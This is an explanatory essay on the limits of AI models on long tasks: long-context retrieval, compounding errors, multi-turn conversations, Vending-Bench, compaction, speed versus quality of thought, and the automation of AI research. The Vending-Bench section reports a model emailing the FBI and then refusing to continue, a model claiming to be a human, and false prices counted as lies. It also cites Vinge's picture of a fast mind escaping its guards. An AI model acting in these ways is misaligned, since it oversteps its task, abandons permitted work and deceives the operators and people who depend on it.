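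A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, and the model can attend to all of them. Comparing this with the four items a person can hold in working memory overstates the model's advantage, because the window is more like a stack of open books than like what a reader has in mind. Gurnee and colleagues found roughly 25 word directions active at once in a model's middle layers, and these might be a closer match for working memory. By that count, the model's advantage is about sixfold, though nobody knows whether one direction is equivalent to one item.

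The model also has to find the right line in the books. Because attention shares add up to one, every other token competes with the one the model needs. If that token gets A times the weight of an ordinary token, and there are N ordinary tokens, its share is

A/(A + N).

If a relevant token gets 1,000 times the attention weight of an ordinary token, it receives 50 percent of the attention among 1,000 ordinary tokens but only 0.1 percent among a million. A misleading token that looks just as relevant takes as much attention as 1,000 ordinary ones.

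### Long texts and similar sentences

In the simplest test of how well a model uses a long context, researchers hide one sentence, such as one that gives a code, in a long unrelated text and ask the model to retrieve it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes this test and several harder ones. It also cites an earlier finding that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long text than from the beginning or end.

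Researchers disagree about how much harm length alone does. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the loss in retrieval to rival statements, which become more common as texts get longer. Neutral filler of the same length did no harm. But in an earlier study that the paper discusses, accuracy fell by at least 7.9 percent at 30,000 tokens even when the researchers blocked attention to every distracting token.

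Models have particular trouble finding the current value of a fact that has been repeatedly updated. If a medical record lists a patient's blood pressure many times, a model may report an old value when asked for the latest. The same paper cites evidence that accuracy falls by a similar amount each time the number of updates doubles. People make this mistake too, for example when they walk to where they parked yesterday.

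Some results of this kind are less dramatic than they look. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) put 50 distracting sentences into a text along with the one that contained the right number. Sentences about a "backup code" did not lower accuracy. When one of the 50 had the same wording as the right sentence but a different number, accuracy fell from 100 to 67 percent, and with two such sentences to 33 percent. Guessing among the matching sentences would score 50 and 33 percent, so the model may have had no way to tell which number was correct.

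*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on tasks with 8,000 to a million tokens of text. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost roughly the same number of points each time the length doubled. Beyond that, some models' scores collapsed, while others lost only 5 to 15 points up to a million tokens. Models that reasoned in writing scored higher on average at every length.

*GraphNIAH* (2026) tested how well models reason about real networks of connections described in a long text. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 71 percent of the time at 200,000 tokens, 64 percent at 500,000 and 60 percent at 922,000. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38 and 44 percent. Neither model's scores changed by a statistically significant amount, and the test was too small to show whether Gemini's decline is real. Luna's low score at every length suggests that it had more trouble with the reasoning than with the amount of text. *Understanding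 Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) likewise found that leading models did well on some 128,000-token tasks but scored much lower when the tasks got harder.

### Small errors over many steps

Mistakes build up over any long task, as they do when a model writes out the 40 cup positions. If each step has a probability p of being right and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of success over t steps is pᵗ.

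| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column is ln(0.5)/ln(p). Going from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like a small gain on a short test, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues that progress on short tests can therefore seem to level off while models complete longer and longer tasks.

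The formula assumes that reliability stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects its errors. The last assumption is often wrong. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes does about as well as one with 99.9 percent reliability per step.

The researchers tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning. The prompt listed five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without reasoning in writing. Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models they compared, was almost always right on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Its accuracy on single turns also declined during the task, whereas people usually get better at a simple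 task with practice.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When all the earlier totals were correct, models with over 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers put in, the more often the models got that turn's addition wrong, even though inherited errors didn't count against their score. Larger models were no less susceptible. A model that learned to predict text may continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

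Training models to reason in writing removed the effect of earlier errors on later accuracy. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 whether all or none of their earlier answers were wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the history also helped ordinary models, while telling them to check their work helped only partly.

In another test, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn and be right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 432 numbers for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models are now more than a year old. Because numbers can be added in any order, the test is weak evidence of how well models handle long tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

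### Conversations that go wrong early

Users often explain what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 complete instructions into short pieces and had another model play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, but a model that is given the melting rate last may already have answered three hours.

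The study covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, models scored 39 percent lower when they got an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they got it all at once. When they got the same pieces together in a single list, they scored only about 5 percent lower, so the wording of the pieces can't explain most of the drop.

Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Models' scores in their best runs fell by 16 percent, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled. Models answered too early, guessed missing details and then relied on those guesses. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem. When the simulated user repeated everything said so far in each new message, models recovered only 15 to 20 percent of the loss.

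In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than a lack of ability. This explanation fits the results from complete instructions. But users who don't yet know exactly what to ask for still face the same practical problem.

Newer models still have it, to a degree that depends on the model and the task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. When they replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged", the final scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller set of conversations, scores rose by 6.9 points with this short replacement and by 6.8 with one as long as the original reply. The earlier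 replies therefore lowered scores because of their content, not their length.

Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 64 percent of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they tried about six replacements per conversation, and some failed conversations would probably go better after almost any small change.

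Scores also fall in conversations based on real questions from patients. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's answers scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 later in the conversation. Patients' follow-up questions may be harder, though, so the conversation's length may not explain all of the decline.

### A year with a vending machine

Some of the strangest failures on long tasks occurred in a simulated vending machine business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models $500, a machine with a $2 daily fee, and tools for emailing suppliers, setting prices and restocking. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and most used around 25 million tokens. The models could see only the last 30,000 tokens, but they could keep notes. Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours.

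| Player | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Many bad runs began when the model tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. A person could have waited a few hours and checked again. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, and when the daily fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime and then refused to go on. In o3-mini's worst run, the model began describing its commands in ordinary sentences, which the program couldn't execute, and continued for about 1,300 messages, long after boredom would have stopped a person.

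Backlund and Petersson also tried removing the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. Sales didn't rise, and the model seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. Waiting no longer cost money, so nothing in the simulation pushed the model to do something else.

A full memory doesn't explain these failures. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up. Across models, the date the memory filled up was almost unrelated to the date sales stopped, with a correlation of 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. A real shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025 went wrong in similar ways. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money and that the model once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

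The best models of 2026 no longer fail in this way. *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder test from Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson built the first one, simulates a full year and includes suppliers who try to cheat. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. The top models tended to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of decline.

Progress has been uneven, however. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235 on average, less than the $11,182 of its predecessor, Opus 5. Andon Labs says models still misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false price in an email to a supplier as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

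### Summaries and sleep-time compute

A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year of *Vending-Bench 2*, far more than a million-token context window can hold. Many agents handle long tasks by compaction. When the window is nearly full, the surrounding program has the model summarize the work so far, then replaces the old text with the summary.

Repeated summaries lose details. If a fact has a 90 percent chance of surviving each summary, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. Compaction can also help by removing old mistakes that would make new ones more likely. But if a summary records a mistake as fact, such as that the vending business has closed, it may preserve the mistake without the evidence that would have exposed it.

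*MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well seven models used evidence from earlier in a conversation, before and after compaction. GPT-5 used it correctly at every stage in 76 of 100 cases. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, got worse as the conversation grew and worse again after compaction, while two smaller models from the same family partly recovered after compaction.

Compaction resembles the weakening of synapses during sleep that Tononi and Cirelli propose, in that both discard most traces of recent activity and keep a few. However, the model has to decide in advance what will matter and put it into words, whereas someone who has slept can often still recognize a face they would never have thought to write down.

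Consolidation also has an engineered counterpart, in which a model works while no one is waiting for an answer. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) gave models the background to a problem before the question. The models worked out what a user might ask, wrote down useful conclusions, and later used these notes to answer. In the same way, a model could go through a company's accounts overnight and note each department's total before anyone asks.

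On two sets of math problems, preparing notes before the question arrived cut the tokens a model needed afterwards to about a fifth, with the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on one set and 18 percent on the other. When ten questions shared the same background, the model could reuse the notes, and the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting for it.

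Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. On one of the sets, models with a large budget at question time did slightly better without preparation. Lin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant material in the notes distracted the model.

Unlike sleep, this preparation changes only text. A pianist who practices a piece in the evening may play it better after a night's sleep because the connections in their brain have changed. The model loses the benefit as soon as its notes leave the context window, unless its developers use them in further training. A person also can't work during the hours they sleep, while an operator can have one copy of the model prepare for later questions while another keeps answering users.

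## Whether speed and numbers can replace quality of thought

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far outperform people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a brain emulation that does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organization. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks vastly better. The difference in quality is roughly like that between people and chimpanzees.

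Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with a million times as many people as ours but no better ways of communicating. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them are alive there at once. To illustrate quality superintelligence, he mentions people who can't recognize a simple tune although their minds are otherwise normal. Similarly, a better mind might have talents that all of us lack. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 5* gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a mental faculty specialized for computer code. Someone with it might notice a bug as quickly as we notice that a car has lost a wheel.

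### Direct and indirect reach

Speed helps most with long chains of dependent steps, and numbers help most with work that divides into parts or needs many kinds of expertise. Bostrom considers better minds more capable than faster or more numerous ones, in a sense he admits is vague, because they could solve problems that the others can't in practice solve alone. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

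One fast mind can do nearly everything that many slower ones can, as *Superintelligence 5* argues, because it can do their tasks one after another. A team usually has more varied knowledge, but a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. That works only if it can take up approaches that don't come naturally to it, which people find hard.

Indirect reach also includes whatever a mind could do by first building another mind. Bostrom claims that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, since each could in time develop the technology to create the others. Fast emulations, for example, might spend ten thousand subjective years studying the brain and then build better minds. Humanity already has the same indirect reach if people can build a superintelligence. The claim is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to build the other mind. It also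 rests on the assumption that human-level minds think well enough to design better ones.

### Vinge's dog

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, doubted that speed alone could replace quality of thought. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight.

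Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", but he didn't think it would be harmless. He imagined a prisoner locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly. Each minute of the guards' time gives the prisoner almost two years to plan, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape within a few years of the prisoner's own time. But he expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed are about 57,000 subjective years. He also thought a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, 3,000 subjective years pass in just over a day.

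The dog example is persuasive because extra time seems so useless to a dog. A dog that can't form the idea of a prime number gets no closer by having a billion more thoughts of the kind it already has. But nobody has run the experiment, and the example shows at most that some minds are below the level at which extra time starts to help. People could be above the only such level, or there could be another one above us.

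### Whether people can understand anything

According to the universality argument, there is no level of thought above the human one. In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and computer scientists generally believe it can compute anything computable. A person with enough paper can follow the same rules. If a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could in principle carry out every step of it, and the two would differ only in speed.

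The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011): people can understand anything that has an explanation, because they can keep creating new explanations and can use computers to make up for a lack of speed or memory. On this view, Vinge's dog fails because it can't create explanations, which a person at the same speed could do.

The first version of the argument is weaker than it seems, because a person can follow steps without understanding them. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that someone who knows no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese with a sufficiently detailed rulebook. Someone who carried out a superintelligent program by hand might likewise write down a correct proof without being able to explain it. That person would also have to get the program from somewhere. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* imagines a monkey that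 is given an absurdly fast universal computer and may know it wants unlimited bananas, but has no idea what to program.

Time is an even bigger obstacle. A language model that uses 100 billion weights per token does about 200 billion multiplications and additions to write one token. A person who did one of these every ten seconds would need 63,000 years. Someone who thought and wrote a million times as fast would still need 23 days, even without making mistakes.

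These objections don't apply to Deutsch's version, which is about understanding an explanation rather than executing a program. However, an explanation could still be too large for a finite memory and lifetime. People get around their small working memory by grouping items and writing things down, but if 50 facts make sense only in relation to one another and can't be grouped, people may never see how they fit together.

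The history of writing supports Deutsch's view. Human brains have probably changed very little since people began to write five thousand years ago, yet people have gone from counting sheep to working out the age of the universe. Few of us can multiply two ten-digit numbers in our heads, but anyone who knows the method can do it on paper. Bostrom puts more weight on the brain's design. He points to isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who have skills far beyond any ape's without belonging to a large society. *Superintelligence 5* replies that such bands still inherit the knowledge of many generations through language, so they don't separate the effect of a better brain from that of accumulated knowledge. Both were probably necessary, since apes have lived in groups for millions of years without inventing writing, and people without writing didn't develop modern physics.

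Even if Deutsch is right, a mind that can understand an idea may not be able to find it in the time available. Mathematicians can take a century to discover a proof that a student can follow in an afternoon.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a lock has a row of on-off switches, and only one setting opens it. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings. A machine that tries a thousand settings a second needs up to 35 years to open a lock with 40 switches. A machine a million times as fast can open a lock with 60 switches in about the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A million of the slower machines working in parallel could also handle only 20 more switches in that time.

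Better thinking helps by ruling out options. If a player considers b moves at each turn and looks d turns ahead, there are about bᵈ positions to examine. With time for N positions, the player can look

d = log N/log b

turns ahead.

| Moves considered per turn | Positions examined | Turns ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹² | 12 |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 18 |
| 3 | 10¹² | 25 |

In a game with ten possible moves each turn, a player who can examine a trillion positions can look 12 turns ahead. Examining a million times as many positions would add only six turns. A second player who examines no more positions than the first, but knows which three of the ten moves deserve attention each turn, can look 25 turns ahead. The first player would have to become ten trillion times as fast to look that far by speed alone.

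This kind of judgment saves more time on longer problems. Cutting the options from ten to three at each turn reduces the search by a factor of (10/3)ᵈ, where d is the number of turns the player looks ahead. That factor is about 400 for five turns, two million for 12 and 12 trillion for 25. A fast mind without this judgment can therefore keep up with a slower mind that has it when the problem is short, but falls far behind when the problem is long. But the judgment has to be reliable. If the best move is among the chosen three 99 percent of the time, the player keeps the right line through all 25 turns 78 percent of the time. At 95 percent per turn, that drops to 28 percent.

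A better method can also look like pure speed to an outside observer. Comparing every record in a list of a million with every other takes about a trillion steps, while sorting the list first takes around 20 million, or 50,000 times fewer. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* notes that in a search through possible designs or theorems, such an improvement may be impossible to tell from a jump in quality.

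Exhaustive search is among the tasks that extra speed helps least. By contrast, the time needed to read documents or check proofs grows roughly in proportion to their length, so a mind a million times as fast can get through about a million times as much in the same time.

### Exchanging training for thinking time

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much computation during play could be replaced by extra computation in training. His programs played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They combined a trained network, which suggested promising moves, with a search that looked ahead. A program given ten times as much training computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during the game. Hex suits this substitution unusually well because its rules determine exactly where each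 move leads and who has won.

Extra computation can similarly make up for a language model's smaller size, but only up to a point. Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small model given extra computation at answer time could outperform one 14 times its size on math problems that the small model sometimes solved without it. On the hardest problems, a larger model was the better use of the computation. The 2025 paper *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* found that a 1-billion-parameter model could outperform a 405-billion-parameter one on a set of competition math problems. The small model wrote many partial solutions and a separate model trained to judge them picked out the promising ones, so some of the quality came from the judge.

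In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested when repeated attempts stop helping. It had GPT-5 attempt FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with known answers, 32 times. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concludes that another hundred attempts would not have let GPT-5 solve many more problems. Even with dozens of runs by several companies' models added, the share of problems solved would probably level off below 70 percent. Those models are out of date, so the figure matters here only as an example of how the gains from repetition run out.

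### Sixty-eight open problems

Open problems are a better test of whether a model can discover something, since no solution exists that it could have been trained on. In summer 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten of them, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody knew how far Astra was ahead of Sol or Claude Fable at this kind of work.

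Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models under the same conditions in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 open conjectures from among them that he considered especially difficult and interesting. He chose only conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

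GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so the same $300 bought roughly twice as much text from Sol, but the extra text didn't make up for the difference between the two models.

Astra could solve these two problems reliably. Counting later attempts, it solved one six times out of six and the other four times out of four, always for less than $300. Without those later attempts, two successes against none would be weak evidence, because if Astra and Sol were equally good and solved two problems between them, Astra would have solved both about a quarter of the time. If each of the other four models had had a 50% chance of solving each problem, the probability of all eight attempts failing would have been 1 in 256.

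The budgets weren't equal at first. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its spending at Sol's prices, which let it spend almost twice the intended amount. They later recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. The budget display also overstated how much money Astra had left, and Astra might have paced itself differently with the right figure.

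They then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra had now solved five problems, up from two, but the cost had risen from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems, so its average success rate on them is probably below 2 percent per attempt. At a rate of 1 percent, a 95 percent chance of solving a problem would require about 300 attempts, which would cost up to $90,000. For some of the problems, the rate may be zero.

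A better model seems to have brought faster progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the test, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that one unreleased model produced those proofs after trying about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and used an average of three hours' worth of computation per solution found. Astra needed 15 or 16 hours for each of its two solutions in the main test, but the times aren't directly comparable because the three hours could have been on one chip or thousands.

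The test partly measures skill with Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's 18-page solution of another Erdős problem grew to 1.2 million lines when someone translated it into Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore find a proof but run out of money while formalizing it. The test also supplies the questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research. Making more attempts at a given conjecture doesn't help with finding the right question.

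### The slow corporation

AI companies would probably use many fast copies of a model for research on AI itself. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), an essay by Greenblatt and Lifland, estimates how much faster that research would go if AI systems did all of it. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing, equal to ten million H100 chips running for a year.

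| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at a leading company | Similar to leading companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. SlowCorp's researchers are slower, while AutomatedCorp's AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match a year of SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in kind, so they expect it to speed up progress at least tenfold too, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that slower researchers would cripple a company but faster ones would barely help it has to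 explain why today's researchers happen to work at the speed where going faster stops helping much.

Even a factor of 20 is far less than proportional, because AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much research time as NormalCorp. The essay assumes that extra staff help less and less, so it treats 50 times as many researchers as worth a factor of about 3.2 (50^0.3). Going from SlowCorp's 800 people to NormalCorp's 4,000 is worth almost as much, a factor of 3.1 (5^0.7).

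A reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that SlowCorp would do badly because the field's methods evolved for companies with far more time and far fewer chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but can't finish a normal training run in a week. If every company had always worked under these conditions, researchers would have developed methods to suit them. Part of SlowCorp's handicap is therefore lack of preparation, which AutomatedCorp would have 50 years to overcome. This is a good reason not to infer the size of the speed-up from the comparison, but it doesn't show that the speed-up would be small.

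Another objection is that researchers need chips as well as time to think, so when chips are scarce and thinking is plentiful, more thinking adds almost nothing. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that the computing available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless for lack of researchers. But a reader replies that progress may depend on the number of experiments near the largest current scale, which didn't grow nearly as much. AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models and run many more experiments on them. That would fail if the important discoveries appear only at large scale, and the same reader doubts that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2.

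AI researchers share the concern about chips. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast, which would mean 900 times as much thinking. The report concludes that computing power for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* adds that the difficulty of finding new algorithms may rise steeply, and that automating parts of research in the past, such as calculation, did not greatly accelerate science.

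Adding more AI researchers may also add less variety than their number suggests. A reader of the essay suggests that a thousand research groups could end up with the same 20 insights 50 times over, and therefore expects a speed-up of 10 rather than 20. The essay assumes that AutomatedCorp has solved this problem, which is a large assumption given how often today's models make the same mistakes.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

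In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked how much more a field would achieve with more intelligence and everything else unchanged. He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics, where a farmer might ask how much more wheat another worker would produce on the same land. He imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

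Amodei listed several limits that these copies would still face. Cells and machines run at their own pace, so the copies would often have to wait. Some questions need data that nobody has, as in particle physics, where theorists already have more ideas than experiments can test. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and habits slow the use of new inventions, and no amount of intelligence can change physical limits such as the speed of light. Amodei thought the copies would find ways around many of the other limits over time, for example by designing faster experiments. For biology, he predicted 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten years, or about ten times the usual rate.

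He expected returns that high for two reasons. A few discoveries have driven much of the progress in biology, and the same researchers often made several of them, which suggests that talent matters a great deal. Some discoveries also came long after they became possible. Scientists knew of the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took about 25 years to realize that they could use the system to edit genes.

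The first reason is weaker than it looks, because success brings money, equipment and attention, which make further success more likely. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, PhilGoetz says that citation patterns fit a model in which scientists cite whoever others already cite, and quality plays hardly any role. He also argues that Watson and Crick were racing people all over the world to find the structure of DNA, and that someone else with the right tools would have found it within months.

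PhilGoetz uses similar reasoning against MegaEarth. He counted significant advances in four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He attributes the fall to how science is organized, because researchers in a field can read and absorb only so much. By that logic, most of MegaEarth's 700,000 Einsteins would go unnoticed. Another reader, who works on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thinks the easy discoveries ran out. The first experiments on graphene won a Nobel Prize and were fairly simple, but within a few years, publishing a paper required building a stack of several layers, which was extremely difficult. Lists of great advances may also include only a limited number of entries per decade, in which case the count would stay flat however much scientists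 achieved.

Growth also depends on equipment, which is another reason to expect less than Amodei does. Epoch AI estimates in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that private research and development accounts for about 10 percent of productivity growth in the United States, while investment in machines, buildings and other capital accounts for about 50 percent. Even the research share depends partly on laboratories and instruments. If AI multiplied the number of new ideas, growth would therefore rise by a much smaller factor, unless companies could also build things faster.

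Amodei's list may be too pessimistic in one respect. How much data it takes to answer a question depends partly on who is thinking about it, just as the number of moves a player must examine depends on the player's judgment. Einstein developed general relativity with very few observations that Newton's theory couldn't explain, and a thousand lesser physicists with ten times as much data might not have managed it. Astronomers still had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to check how far the sun bends starlight.
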